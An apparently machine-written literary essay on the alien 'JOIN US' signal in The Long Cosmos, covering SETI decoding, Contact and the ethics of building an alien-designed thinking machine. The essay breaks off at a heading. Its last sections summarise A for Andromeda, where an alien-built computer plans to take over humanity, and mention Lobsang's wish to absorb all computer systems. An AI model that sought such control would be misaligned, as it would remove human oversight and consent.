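# The "Join Us" Signal in The Long Cosmos: An Alien Invitation to Build a Thinking Machine

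## The Long Earth novels and how the last one was written

*The Long Cosmos*, by Terry Pratchett and Stephen Baxter (2016), is the last of five science fiction novels about the Long Earth, a chain of parallel Earths that humans have begun to settle. In 2070, radio telescopes on many of these worlds pick up a message from the direction of the galactic centre. The message reads "JOIN US" and contains instructions for building an artificial intelligence. People build the machine, a computer the size of a continent, and in 2071 a small party uses it to travel far beyond the chain of Earths.

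News reports in the novel treat the message as a SETI signal. In SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, researchers look for other civilisations, mainly by listening with radio telescopes for signals that no natural process would produce. They do not send signals themselves, and outside fiction they have yet to confirm a detection.

### The chain of worlds and its rules

The series starts from Step Day, in 2015, when an inventor named Willis Linsay posts plans online for a Stepper box, a gadget made of simple circuitry, a three-position switch and a potato for power. Whoever builds one and turns the switch vanishes from the original Earth, later called Datum Earth, and arrives at the same spot on another Earth next door. Turning the switch the same way again leads to a further world, apparently without end. People call the two directions along the chain East and West, and number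 the worlds by counting steps from the Datum, so Madison West 5 is the town five steps West of Madison, Wisconsin. Humans evolved only on the Datum, and the other worlds had forests and animals but no people until the steppers came.

Stepping has limits. Abigail Nussbaum, who reviewed the first novel for the magazine Strange Horizons, notes that a Stepper works only for the person who built it; one character explains that building it unlocks an ability already in the mind. Most people feel sick for a while after a step. Some people, called phobics, cannot step at all, and a few natural steppers can do it without a Stepper. Nobody can carry iron between worlds, so settlers travel with bronze tools. A town that wants iron must have its own forge, which the townspeople cannot take with them if they move on.

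The other difficulty is sending messages between worlds. Fifty-five years after Step Day, people still have to carry them. One group of online friends keeps in touch partly by passing memory chips from world to world. When the US Navy wants to recall an admiral from more than two hundred million steps away, it has to send a fast ship after her with a note. So a signal that appears in the skies of many worlds at the same time baffles the first astronomers who study it.

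About two million steps out, one Earth in the chain is missing because an asteroid destroyed it, and a traveller who steps there comes out in open space. Engineers use this place, which they call the Gap, to reach space without a launch from the ground. Among other things, they build the radio telescope there that records the message, which the characters come to call the Invitation. The telescope is not yet finished when the message arrives.

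Characters discover a third direction late in the series. In the fourth book, *The Long Utopia* (2015), Joshua Valienté, the hero of the series, hears a story he does not believe, about a man with a hangover who stepped "North" by accident and saw the whole Galaxy from outside. The teller is a known liar, but Pratchett and Baxter add that Joshua would later realise he had missed some early clues in the story. In the same book, a ten-year-old boy takes the first confirmed human step North, in 2052 according to the podcast Pratchat's timeline of the series. North leads off the chain, and the party of 2071 goes that way.

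### Who lives there in 2070

The Yellowstone supervolcano erupted on Datum Earth in 2040, and the volcanic winter that followed has not lifted thirty years later. Refugees poured into the Low Earths, the worlds a few steps away. One of their destinations, Miami West 4, had been a minor suburb of the Datum city. Within about eight years it became a crowded, lawless camp and then the building site of a space elevator. Other places recovered less, and an English parish on a Low Earth still burns wood for its electricity in 2070. Industry is scattered over many worlds, and the builders of the machine have to seek help from all the industrial worlds of mankind, according to the synopsis of *The Long Cosmos* on Pratchett's official website.

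Those builders are the Next, a small population of people far more intelligent than ordinary humans. They came to public notice in the 2040s as brilliant children, and they frightened ordinary people. The US government detained a group of them at a facility in Pearl Harbor. In 2045 Joshua and another explorer, Sally Linsay, helped them escape, and Joshua persuaded a naval officer, Maggie Kauffman, not to blow them up. The Next then withdrew to a hidden settlement called the Grange. They generally hold ordinary humanity in contempt, according to the Kirkus review of *The Long Cosmos*, but by 2070 some of them work alongside humans. The first two astronomers to puzzle over the Invitation are a Next woman and her younger human colleague. The Next now need human factories to build the machine, so the project starts with this history between the two groups.

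The trolls are big, black-haired, ape-like beings who step naturally. They use stone blades and sharpened sticks but have no weapon that works at a distance, and they hunt across several worlds at once. Scouts step to the world where the prey is, watch it, then return and report in dance, gesture and hooting. Trolls share what they know through song. Their long call carries news between bands on thousands of worlds, and certain older trolls remember its contents permanently. Trolls have no radio, but they also notice the Invitation. One of the older trolls, whom Joshua later names Sancho, drops his meat in the middle of a feast because he has sensed something beyond the horizon. Niall Harrison, who reviewed the first book alongside Nussbaum, complained that readers never see through the eyes of such creatures, which they do in the first chapter of the last book.

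Lobsang is an artificial intelligence who says he is a reincarnated Tibetan motorcycle repairman. He demanded full human rights on that basis, and the case spent years in the courts. Nobody has disproved his claim. The Herald's reviewer thinks his name refers to Lobsang Rampa, a supposed lama who sold many books in the 1950s and turned out to be a plumber from Devon. Lobsang exists in several copies, which can split and merge, and he meets his friends in robot bodies. For a long time he ran much of Datum Earth. He expected eventually to absorb all of mankind's computer systems and keep everyone safe forever, which Sally Linsay told him was subordination. The Yellowstone eruption damaged him badly. He faked his death in 2045, lived for a while as a farmer named George, and by 2070 had retreated into a virtual world. So when the plans for another enormous artificial mind arrive, the people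 of the Long Earth have already lived with one, and their experience of it has been mixed.

Joshua is a natural stepper. His fifteen-year-old mother stepped to another Earth while giving birth to him in 2002, and for a few moments she left him there as the only human being. Nuns in Madison raised him. In 2030 he and Lobsang made the first long airship journey down the chain, which made him famous, and he has been slipping away from other people ever since. At the start of *The Long Cosmos* he is sixty-seven, a widower, and barely on speaking terms with his son. He experiences the Invitation as a headache and a distant sound, and he tells it to leave him alone.

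Joshua goes alone into the High Meggers, the remote worlds a million or more steps out, where the trip turns into a disaster. Sancho rescues him, and the two then rescue Joshua's son. Meanwhile Joshua's friend Nelson Azikiwe, a retired clergyman, learns that he has a grandson, loses him when the living island the boy is on steps away, and looks for Lobsang to ask for help. These errands bring together most of the party of 2071, which includes Joshua, Sancho, a new version of Lobsang, the by then retired admiral Maggie Kauffman, one of the Next, and a boy from the children's home where Joshua grew up.

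### Two authors and a deadline

Pratchett was famous for Discworld, a long series of comic fantasies. Baxter writes hard science fiction, which tries to stay close to real science. They met in 1992 at an event for Arthur C. Clarke, Baxter recalled in The Independent's *How We Met* (2012). After that, their publisher used to seat them together at dinners, where Pratchett would ask for news of "the quantum". Pratchett came up with the idea of a chain of Earths. In the 1980s he wrote two short stories and an unfinished novel about it, according to GamesRadar+'s *The Long Earth*, but he dropped it when Discworld began to sell. When he returned to the idea, he wanted a partner who could "use the word quantum with a straight face", he told Jonathan Wright in *Terry Pratchett And Stephen Baxter Interviewed*.

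According to Baxter's foreword to *The Long Cosmos*, Pratchett mentioned the old storyline at a dinner party in early 2010, and the two decided to write it together before the evening ended. They planned two books. By December 2011, when they finished a draft of the first, they had split it into two. They also wanted to add a volume about Mars and were working out how to reach "a grand cosmic climax for the whole series". They took their publishers a plan for five books.

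Pratchett and Baxter wrote the books faster than the yearly publication schedule required. Pratchett had announced in 2007 that he had early-onset Alzheimer's disease, and he had other books he wanted to write. By August 2013 the publishers had drafts of the last three volumes. The two men kept revising and met for the last time in autumn 2014, when their work included the passages about giant trees that begin in chapter 39 of The Long Cosmos. Pratchett died in March 2015, and Baxter saw the book through editing and publication alone.

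Pratchett seems to have done little work on the series after August 2013. *#Pratchat69 Notes and Errata* (Ben, 2023), which relies mostly on Marc Burrows's biography of Pratchett, describes the drafts as full collaborations up to that year and the later polishing as Baxter's, with minimal involvement from Pratchett. In SFFWorld's *Stephen Baxter Interview* (2015), Baxter said that after 2013 they went back, revised and developed fresh ideas, but the series "was basically done". The two accounts are broadly consistent. They fit less well with the remark by The Herald's reviewer that Pratchett and Baxter completed the novel in some haste, because although the drafting was quick, almost three years then passed before publication in June 2016.

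### Whose opinions are in it

Reviewers thought the book sounded mostly like Baxter. The Herald's critic found it "very much more like a Baxter novel", although full of Pratchett's satire and playfulness. The Kirkus Reviews critic found Baxter's tone pedantic and wanted more of Pratchett's warmth. Roz Shea, in Bookreporter's review of *The Long Cosmos*, thought this volume was stronger than the earlier ones on science and technology, which she saw as Baxter's area. Her review may not be reliable on details, since it wrongly credits Joshua with inventing the Stepper. The critic in South China Morning Post's *Book review* focused more on the plan than the prose, writing that Pratchett worked on what he could and Baxter finished the series as both had intended.

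All but the last of these are judgements of tone. A reader may recognise Baxter's sentences without knowing which man wanted the aliens to be friendly. Pratchett and Baxter could not always tell their own work apart either. For the first book they agreed an outline, took a strand each, and then went through the combined draft line by line. Baxter has said they wrote the later books in much the same way. Pratchett told Wright that he could pick out some bits as his own, but no longer knew who had written much of the text. In the same interview they tried to settle who had invented a soldier in the opening pages of the first novel. Baxter had thought of him and Pratchett had developed him, and they agreed that he was "ours".

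Nussbaum saw Baxter's mark on most pages of *The Long Earth*, the first book, but she came to think that Pratchett's influence was more central. She argues that Pratchett's novels nearly always take place in an intentional universe, where some force is steering people towards a purpose or at least a story. One would not expect such a force in Baxter's kind of science fiction, which usually makes people look tiny against their surroundings, yet the characters in *The Long Earth* keep asking what the chain of worlds is for. If she is right, the idea behind the Invitation, that something out there has plans for humanity, may owe more to Pratchett than to Baxter, whoever wrote the radio telescope scenes. This is an extrapolation, because she was writing about the first volume, well before the fifth appeared.

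Some of the plot did not originate with Pratchett or Baxter. The Herald's reviewer points out its debt to Carl Sagan's *Contact*, in which a message from space also contains the design of a machine, and a boy in *The Long Cosmos* is fascinated by the film of *Contact*. The story also needed somebody to accept the invitation, whatever Pratchett and Baxter thought a real government should do, because without the machine there would have been no voyage and no grand climax.

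The novel is weak evidence of what Baxter himself believes about messages from extraterrestrials. He had the last word on the text and let the story stand, which suggests that he didn't strongly object to anything in it. But he was finishing a dead friend's book to a plan they had made together, and he would have had good reason to keep to that plan even if his own views differed. His views are easier to find in the non-fiction he has written on contact policy under his own name.

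## How the message arrives and how it is read

In one of those papers, from 2009, Baxter considered how long people would need to understand a message from another civilisation. In the first chapter of *The Long Cosmos*, people understand the signal almost immediately. Its two words are already on a tablet screen in English when two astronomers start arguing about it.

### At the telescope

Stella Welch, the older astronomer, is one of the Next, and she wrote the textbooks that her colleague Dev Bilaniuk studied from. They are floating inside the Brick Moon, a structure in space at the Gap. Welch first complains that their radio telescope, Cyclops, isn't finished. Dev replies that tests on parts of the array had gone well. The crew were switching between sample targets when the signal turned up in the data feed and, as he puts it, "downloaded itself".

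She is more bothered that telescopes on Datum Earth and the Low Earths have received the same thing. Each world in the chain has its own sky, so a beacon in one sky should be undetectable in all the others. Dev hesitantly mentions strange reports about the trolls' long call too, but Welch seems to dismiss them.

The message carries its own decryption algorithm, which Welch compares to a computer virus and which translates the content into English without any help. It also works for other human languages. Dev's team tried it on a tablet belonging to a native Chinese speaker in the crew, and Dev's employers reprimanded him for it. He thinks a lot more information lies beneath the words "Join Us", and that they may need the whole of Cyclops to extract it. He and Welch agree that the next step is a bigger telescope.

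The telescope's name almost certainly comes from a real design. According to The SETI League's *Announcing the Reprint of the Cyclops Report*, a team under Bernard Oliver, a vice-president of Hewlett-Packard, spent ten weeks in 1971 planning the ultimate SETI receiver. The full version, which was never built, would have had between 1,000 and 2,500 dishes, each 100 metres across, and cost 6 to 10 billion dollars. Because nobody knew how far away the nearest civilisation might be, Oliver and Billingham (1971), in *Project Cyclops*, proposed starting with the smallest system that might work and enlarging it until it succeeded. Welch finds a detection with a half-built array absurd, but it is roughly what they were hoping for. However, they were thinking of civilisations within about 1,000 light years, and Welch suspects that this one is much further away.

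### English from 26,000 light years away

Welch places the sender in the direction of the constellation Sagittarius, perhaps close to the centre of the Galaxy, about 26,000 light years from Earth. A radio signal arriving from there in 2070 would have left around 24,000 BC, during the last ice age and before English or Chinese existed.

Human radio signals have barely begun the trip in the other direction. The earliest experiments date from the late 1880s, so by 2070 any trace of them will have travelled less than 200 light years. The first broadcast strong enough to spread among the nearby stars carried Adolf Hitler's voice, according to *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Fermi Paradox* (2016). If that was the television broadcast of the 1936 Olympics, it will have travelled 134 light years by 2070, about 0.5% of the distance to the galactic centre. It would arrive there around the year 27,900,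 and a reply would reach Earth around 53,900.

Perhaps the sender is much nearer and lies in the same direction. To hear a broadcast from 1936 and answer by 2070, it would have to be within 67 light years. That limit applies only to Datum Earth. The other Earths had no human radio before Step Day in 2015, so for them the limit is less than 28 light years. Hearing the broadcasts would also not be enough to understand them. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Fermi Paradox* points out that listeners elsewhere would lack our file formats, compression methods and languages, so they could recognise most human signals as artificial without understanding any of them.

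Dev answers that he is used to sharing a world with beings cleverer than himself, and that these "Sagittarians" must be cleverer still. "They wanted to talk to us, and they knew how." This is a sensible attitude for a man who works with the Next, but it doesn't explain anything. However clever the senders were, they didn't have the information to work out in 24,000 BC which sounds and letters the English would one day use for "join".

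The Chinese tablet suggests a better explanation. If the output depends on whose device it is, the program may be picking up the language from the device, which is full of text and dictionaries. The senders would then not need to know English, only how to write a program that can learn a language from examples. McConnell (2021), in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, looked at what a civilisation could achieve by enclosing computer programs in a message, including whether a complex enough program could become conscious once the receivers ran it. But a program is a list of instructions for a particular kind of machine, and the novel's senders had no chance to study human tablets or languages. In real life, the receivers would have to work out what the instructions meant and build or simulate a suitable computer before the program could run. In the novel the program starts by itself, which is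 harder to accept than its use of English.

The book may give a fuller explanation later, but its reviewers don't mention one. The Herald and the podcast Pratchat describe the message without one, and the South China Morning Post's critic warned readers that not all their questions would be answered.

### What the Quizmasters think

The news media of the Low Earths soon lose interest in the Invitation, but the Quizmasters, an online group that includes the retired clergyman Nelson Azikiwe, stay interested. They are old, grumpy and suspicious. Some accept that the Invitation is a SETI message. Others reject that explanation because it is the obvious one, and suggest a secret military experiment, a virus planted by a corporation, or the first move in a Chinese invasion of an America still crippled after Yellowstone.

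The skeptics have a stronger case than the novel's tone implies. If humans made the message, its use of English and Chinese is easy to explain, because humans know both languages and already write software that adapts to its user. Anyone who had seen only the tablet should suspect a hoax.

The virus theory is the easiest to test. Astronomers could record an antenna's raw output on a computer that has never been connected to a network, then disconnect the antenna and record again. A signal from the sky would appear in the first recording but not the second.

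Astronomers would start by pointing the telescope away from the source to help rule out a hidden military transmitter. Centauri Dreams' *On Astronomical Accidents, and the Proxima Centauri ‘Signal’ that Wasn’t* (2024) describes a candidate signal that the Parkes dish in Australia picked up from the direction of Proxima Centauri. The signal disappeared whenever the dish pointed elsewhere and came back when it returned, and its frequency drifted much as one would expect from a transmitter on an orbiting planet, but it was a false alarm. Two telescopes on different continents would therefore be a better test than one, because a satellite would appear in different parts of the sky from each of them, while a source thousands of light years away would not.

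The Long Earth offers a much stronger test. A hoaxer couldn't broadcast from one world to another, so they would have to take a transmitter to every world that has a telescope, including a world two million steps away, place each transmitter in the correct part of the sky, and get them all working at about the same time. A government might manage this on a few Low Earths, but it would have no obvious reason to include the Gap, and an invasion plan that depended on the Gap would be very odd. A human author would also become very unlikely if the buried data contained working science that even the Next did not have.

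Welch dismissed the most telling evidence. Trolls have no tablets for a virus to infect and no radio for an army to transmit to, yet Sancho senses the message in a remote world, and the publisher's synopsis of *The Long Cosmos* says that the Great Traversers, the living islands, pick it up too. None of the human theories explain this. The ordinary SETI theory doesn't either, since radio waves from the galactic centre would not disturb a troll at his dinner or give Joshua a headache. Radio seems to be only one of the ways the senders can reach people. If they have another channel connecting all the worlds, they may have used it to learn about humans, and the 26,000 light years would no longer matter. This is a guess, but it fits the first chapter better than anything the Quizmasters propose.

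### How long reading ought to take

SETI researchers expect a much plainer signal. They have mostly looked for signals no more than a few hertz wide, because pulsars, quasars and interstellar gas do not produce radio emission in such a narrow band, as *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (2023) explains. They expect the signal to come from one source in one sky, and the sender to know nothing about the listeners, so that the two sides have only science and mathematics in common. The cryptologist Callimahos, in *Communications Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, thought a real message would open with signals designed to attract attention, followed by early "language lessons" mixed with technical information to bring the recipients up to the senders' level.

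A few people have tested how hard such lessons would be. In *Testing SETI Message Designs*, Busch and Reddick (2009) describe how Busch wrote a 75-kilobit message and gave Reddick the encoded data without telling her how it worked. She deciphered it accurately, which is encouraging, but both of them were human and had learned the same mathematics. *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (2017), which describes a similar challenge to the public, concedes that a realistic test would need two civilisations that had developed astronomy independently.

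A later exercise, A Sign in Space, went less smoothly. An artist, a programmer and a scientist designed a simulated alien message, as described in Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?*, and three observatories received it on 24 May 2023. Only three people knew what it contained. Universe Today's *A sign from space simulates what it would be like to get* reported the first partial results within days, from people who had extracted the data from the transmission. A father and daughter, Ken and Keli Chaffin, decoded the message itself more than a year after it arrived, according to The Blaze's *A signal from outer space has finally been decoded*. Even then its meaning was unclear, although its designers were human and wanted other people to solve it.

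In *Renaissance Versus Revelation*, Baxter (2009) argued that the senders could design their signal for rapid decryption. He therefore questioned the common assumption that decoding would be slow and give society time to adjust, which results like the one above might seem to support. He compared the long study of a difficult message to the normal progress of science, and called this a renaissance. An easy message might have an immediate impact, more like a religious revelation, and he thought this was more likely to destabilise society.

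Baxter has presented academic papers at SETI conferences, as he mentioned in Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight*. In *Imaging the Alien* (2009), which he wrote for specialists, he suggested that the more thoughtful science fiction could give SETI researchers a bank of thought experiments. The Invitation could be read as one of these. It is an extreme case of the rapidly decoded signal he had warned about, and he and Pratchett drafted the novel within four years of the paper.

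Yet after a flurry of reports about humanity's galactic future or its imminent doom, most people forget about the message. This doesn't refute the paper, since two words give people very little to act on. The instructions that could change society are in the data underneath, and the Next, a small and secretive group, work on those. Baxter's abstract contrasts fast and slow decoding for humanity as a whole. It doesn't mention the possibility that a small group gets the instructions while everyone else learns almost nothing, which seems at least as worrying as either.

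Because the message translates itself, Pratchett and Baxter can also skip the years people would otherwise spend unable to read it, along with the rival translations and the quarrels over who may see the data. The signal arrives in March 2070, and according to Ben's timeline the machine is nearly complete in 2071.

### The comparison with *Contact*

Carl Sagan, an astronomer who did SETI research, made those years a large part of *Contact* (1985). According to *The Dream of the Numinous*, Mark R. Kelly's chapter-by-chapter summary in Black Gate, the astronomer Ellie Arroway detects a signal from the star Vega in chapter 4, and her colleagues do not find the key to the full message until chapter 14 of 24.

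In *Contact*, the signal begins as a series of prime numbers, which no known natural process would produce. The polarisation of the radio waves carries a second layer, a television picture of Hitler opening the 1936 Olympics. A third layer contains thousands of pages, with diagrams of a machine. The Earth's rotation hides Vega from any one country for part of each day, so the Americans need other nations, including the Soviet Union, to record the missing pages. When the message starts to repeat, the scientists have still not found an introduction explaining how to read it. They eventually find one hidden in the phase of the waves. It starts with symbols for "true", "false" and "equals" and works up to chemistry and quantum mechanics, which is very close to what Callimahos expected.

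Sagan's timeline is also consistent with the speed of light. Vega is about 25 light years away, so a broadcast from 1936 could return by 1986, well before the machine runs at the end of 1999. The senders don't need to understand German, because they return the pictures only to prove they received them and then teach their own language from the beginning. Arroway's team suspects a hoax when Hitler appears, much as the Quizmasters do over the English, but *Contact* gives a physical explanation.

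Pratchett and Baxter borrowed openly from this plot, and Baxter consulted Wisconsin residents who had a connection with the character of Arroway, as Tony Black's review for Flickering Myth (2016) notes. In the 1997 film, which fascinates the boy in The Long Cosmos, the machine carries one person instead of the five in Sagan's book. Both versions of the machine are means of transport, whereas the Invitation describes a computer that can think.

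The order of events also differs. The scientists in *Contact* decode the instructions before they build, while the Next in *The Long Cosmos*, according to Publishers Weekly's review, build their computer to decipher the message further.

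## The Thinker and what it means to join a larger mind

The data beneath the words "JOIN US" include plans for building a computer, and the Next are the first to understand them. The builders call the computer the Thinker, though the American publisher calls it the Machine.

### How they build it

The Next can read the plans but have almost no industry. They own several kinds of 3-D printer, including one for food, but none that works on a large scale. TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki about storytelling devices, quotes Roberta, one of the Next, who expects the project to stall until her people have large factories of their own, presumably run by robots.

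Their other option is to ask for help from people they call "dim-bulbs", as TransCentury's *The Long Earth 5* (2016) notes. They seem to ask quietly at first. Paul Walsh's Goodreads review of *The Long Cosmos* describes a boy at Joshua's old children's home who notices patterns in travellers' stories and discovers a secret call for helpers. The Next also enlist two workers from the Gap, and Maggie Kauffman returns from her voyage to oversee cooperation between the Next and ordinary humans. Tony Black also lists "sinister corporations" among the participants.

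Publishers Weekly's review of *The Long Cosmos* places the machine on "a distant Earth", without giving its number. The Long Earth has many empty continents, but supplying one is hard. Steel parts can't cross between worlds, but iron oxide can, so the builders could bring it in and smelt it on site, or they could design the machine without steel parts. They also have to coordinate factories on many worlds through hand-carried messages.

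The Thinker may have to be so large because signals can't pass between worlds, which means that any machine that has to think as a unit must fit on a single Earth. An engineer might prefer to put a modest computer on each of the millions of empty Earths, but those computers couldn't exchange signals, so they would never work as one machine.

The schedule is harder to believe. In Pratchat's timeline, the Next start the project in 2070, and the Thinker is nearly complete in 2071. If the continent is a disc 4,500 km across, about the width of the United States, its area is some 16 million square kilometres. The builders would have to cover an area slightly larger than Switzerland every day to fill it in a year. Perhaps most of the continent is bare land between scattered installations, or the machine does much of its own building. The latter would fit the American publisher's description of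 *The Long Cosmos*, in which the plans are for "kick-starting the development" of the intelligence.

The series has a discouraging precedent for machines that build themselves. In 2038 a man was using a matter printer to give settlers the complete works of Shakespeare. The printer made a faulty copy of itself, which multiplied until everyone had to leave that Earth.

### Three steps North

A Goodreads reader named Lee found the Thinker's purpose "never particularly explained", but reports that it somehow tells people how to step between different planets. Scheuer (2017), in *The Long Cosmos (Long Earth Cycle book 5)*, calls it "a travelling device". If the Thinker teaches people to step North, they take the ability with them, but if it transports them, they may need the machine to get home.

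Teaching seems more likely, because natural steppers already move between Earths without any device. Thomas Edmund, another Goodreads reader, thought stepping turned out to be a sort of metaphor for intelligence and imagination. If he is right, the Thinker works by changing what people can imagine.

People had stepped North without the Thinker. In 2052 a boy did so at New Springfield, on Earth West 1,217,756, where the Long Earth had become tangled with the chain of worlds belonging to a distant planet. There he found silver beetles, creatures that were partly machine. The Thinker seems to offer a way North that doesn't depend on finding such a tangle. But the last beings humans met from that direction were the beetles, which destroyed New Springfield's Earth in 2059.

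The party of 2071 takes three steps and sees three alien planets, all in about the last tenth of the book. According to a reader's review on StoryGraph, the party includes two engineers and a child who has stowed away. The party is partly searching for Nelson's missing grandson. Second Person Singular, the living island that carried him off, may have stepped away to accept the Invitation, in which case the boy went along without anyone asking him.

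### What the senders want

According to the British publisher's synopsis of *The Long Cosmos*, the machine will reveal the senders' "ultimate, life-affirming goal". The American publisher's description probably gives the same goal, but presents it as what Joshua learns about the purpose of life in the Long Earth. There, "we cultivate the cosmos" so that this universe holds as much life and joy as it can, and to prepare for the universes that follow it. This answers a question Joshua asks at his wife's grave on the first page: "What's it all about, honey?"

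The part about new universes has a parallel in the first chapter. Lobsang, living as a novice monk in a virtual Tibet, hears a voice argue that the cosmos is finite and that humanity must rise to its challenges or die with it. If this universe will end, anyone who wants life to continue has to think about the next one. The voice may be Lobsang's own memory, since he responds by calling out Joshua's name.

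More life and joy in the universe is an attractive goal, but it doesn't settle the terms of membership. A civilisation could sincerely want this and still treat its newest members as gardeners treat plants, cultivating them without consulting them and pulling some of them up.

The goal also doesn't settle whether the senders are one mind or many. "Us" and "we" are plural, and Dev talks about "Sagittarians", but he is guessing. According to TV Tropes, Lobsang explains the message's timing by comparing it to the film *Star Trek: First Contact*. In that film, aliens introduce themselves after they detect humans' first faster-than-light flight, and humans later belong to a federation of separate species. The comparison suggests that the senders are a community, but it doesn't explain why the trolls, who were stepping long before humans built Stepper boxes, heard nothing until 2070.

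Publishers Weekly's critic writes that Joshua "discovers just what lies at the heart of the galaxy". Goodreads readers who recount the ending mention three planets and Lobsang's theories about what happened on them, and several complain that little is explained. On this evidence, the novel doesn't clearly describe either a single galaxy-wide mind or a community of separate ones. The message more naturally suggests a community, and the "galactic mind" is an interpretation.

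### Could a galaxy think?

The speed of light is another reason to doubt the galactic mind. Light crosses a 4,500 km continent in about 15 milliseconds, so a signal could cross the Thinker twenty times in the roughly 0.3 seconds a person needs to notice something and respond. Processors on opposite coasts could therefore contribute to the same thought at about human speed. But a processor running at a billion cycles a second would complete 15 million cycles before a signal arrived from the far coast, so it would have to work mostly with nearby processors.

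Anders Sandberg's 1999 paper on the physics of very large computers considers much bigger machines. A larger machine can have more memory and processing, but signals take longer to cross it and heat has further to travel to escape. One of his designs, Zeus, is a sphere somewhat larger than the Earth. Light would still cross it in less than a tenth of a second, so by this test it could be one mind.

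The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. Twenty crossings by radio would take two million years, several times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. A mind might work that slowly if its parts lasted long enough, but they would change while they waited. Distant regions could keep a common archive but could barely think together, because each would live through up to 100,000 years of its own history before it heard from the other side. By then, the people who had asked a question might have died out or become a different species.

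In *Star Maker* (1937), Olaf Stapledon avoids the delay of light-speed communication by using telepathy. His narrator leaves his body, travels among the stars and joins a growing group of explorers from other worlds, who think together while keeping their own points of view. Later, whole worlds become conscious minds and begin to combine. Stapledon also describes what membership is like for the members. Accounts of *The Long Cosmos* contain no comparable description.

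Stepping North could serve some of the same purpose. If a step takes no noticeable time however far apart the two planets are, the delay depends on the number of steps, not the distance. The ship that brings Kauffman home passes four Earths a second as it picks up speed. A ship that could step North at that rate would take three steps in under a second, less time than light takes to reach the Moon, and it could carry a hold full of memory chips.

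There is no sign that ships can do this. But if one step were enough to cross the Galaxy, even a courier who made one step a day would reduce the twenty crossings from two million years to twenty days. A mind that relied on such couriers would be slow, but it would finish its thoughts within its members' lifetimes. The senders may not need couriers if they have whatever channel reached Sancho and Joshua without a radio. A galactic mind is therefore possible under the novel's rules, though the text doesn't establish that one exists.

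### Four ways of joining

Whoever the senders are, a prospective member would want to know whether it will survive as an individual, whether it can refuse, and whether it can leave later. The series contains several larger wholes that people and other creatures join, and the answers vary widely among them.

The worst is First Person Singular, whom Joshua and Lobsang meet at the end of their journey in 2030. She is a living biosphere that spreads from Earth to Earth, absorbing everything alive without asking permission. TV Tropes doubts that she even knows what hurting someone means. Nothing indicates that the creatures she absorbs survive as individuals or can get out again. She bears nobody any malice and could fairly claim to be spreading life, so a life-affirming goal doesn't rule out this kind of harm.

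Lobsang left one of his robot bodies with First Person Singular to negotiate, and in 2058 Joshua and Sally Linsay brought him back from an Earth more than 174 million steps West. He was still himself, which shows that someone could deal with her and keep a separate mind, but the same may not be true for a creature made of flesh. Second Person Singular is gentler. People live on her and keep their own minds, but they can't choose where she goes, as Nelson's family found out.

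The trolls share memory. Their name for Sancho is a motif in their endless song and a sort of summary of who he is, so a troll's individuality is part of what the group remembers. Older trolls like him serve as libraries for the rest, and Joshua finds some of them living in caverns under the roots of trees as tall as mountains. Sancho can also leave his band, and he does so to travel with Joshua and join the voyage North.

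A troll presumably can't take back what others have already learned from him. Near the end of the book, Sancho hums "Pack Up Your Troubles", which trolls picked up from a soldier in the First World War. The tune has outlived the soldier and lasted for more than 150 years. Being remembered is a much weaker kind of survival than staying alive, but it works over long delays, so a galaxy with nothing faster than radio could have a long call of its own.

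Lobsang's copies raise a stranger problem. By 2058, the copy who had stayed with First Person Singular had spent 28 years apart from the copy who became George, farmed and adopted a son. TV Tropes lists them as characters who have grown apart. If two such copies merged, all their memories might survive, but neither would carry on as he had been. Splitting again wouldn't undo this, because both new copies would remember both lives. Each copy can apparently refuse, since these two could meet and remain distinct. Lobsang may not mind this much, as he already believes that he died as a motorcycle repairman and continued as a computer, but someone with a more ordinary view of death should be wary of the same offer.

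The builders of the Thinker give up the least. The Next remain Next, the humans remain human, and a factory owner can decline an order or stop supplying parts. Some of the Next, a faction called the Humble, oppose the project altogether. However, the builders learn little from joining each other about the terms on which they would join the senders. The Thinker's own position is also unclear. It is an artificial mind that others are making for a purpose, and nobody seems to ask whether it wants to serve that purpose. Somebody should have thought to ask, because according to TV Tropes, artificial minds did not earn any protection by passing for human in conversation, and Lobsang got human rights by declaring himself a reincarnated man.

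### "Leave me alone"

Joshua is standing beside his wife's marker stone when the call reaches him. He refuses at once, saying "Leave me alone, damn it!" and stepping away to another world. The call continues anyway, and the chapter ends with "JOIN US" repeated three times.

He has good reason to be suspicious. As a young man he could feel a presence across millions of worlds, and it turned out to be First Person Singular. Now something is calling from the High Meggers again. The senders haven't absorbed him or forced him to do anything, but they have put a noise in his head that he can't switch off, even if he turns down the offer.

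Joshua also can't prevent other people from accepting the invitation. The British publisher describes the Thinker as a device that will alter the Long Earth's place within the cosmos, and that change will apply to Joshua as much as to the Thinker's builders. In this respect cooperation is less voluntary than it looks, because a builder can leave the project, but a bystander can't easily avoid its effects.

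Joshua eventually chooses to go North with friends, partly to find a friend's grandchild, and he seems to get home. A Goodreads reader named Sarah describes his reconciliation with his son and a closing scene in which Joshua's baby granddaughter, Helen, lies in Sancho's survival blanket. This suggests that visitors can leave. It is harder to tell whether members can, because nothing in these accounts of the voyage shows Joshua becoming one.

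## Whether to build what an alien message describes

According to TV Tropes, Pratchett and Baxter use two older stories in *The Long Cosmos* to illustrate what could happen to people who receive a message like the Invitation. The good outcome is *Contact*, where the machine carries its passengers to the aliens and back. The bad one is *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 BBC television serial by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the scriptwriter John Elliot.

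### *Contact* and *A for Andromeda*

In *A for Andromeda*, scientists receive a radio message that describes an advanced computer and includes a program to run on it. They build the computer, which produces instructions for making a living creature. The result is a young woman they call Andromeda. In Cooper's (2026) account of the plot in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, she is the computer's slave, and it plans to use her to take over humanity. She and the computer design advanced technology for the military. *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* (Turchin, 2018) points out that the people in charge are suspicious at first but want the technology too much to stop. The main characters destroy the computer, and Andromeda apparently dies with it, although she is alive in the sequel.

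The builders in both stories build a machine without knowing what it will do. Some people in *Contact* fear it is a weapon, and the characters reassure themselves that such advanced aliens could find simpler ways to destroy life on Earth. Hoyle's scientists could have reasoned the same way and been wrong, because aliens who can't reach Earth need someone there to build for them. The stories end differently because Sagan and Hoyle gave the aliens different intentions, which the builders can't know in advance.

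### The Humble

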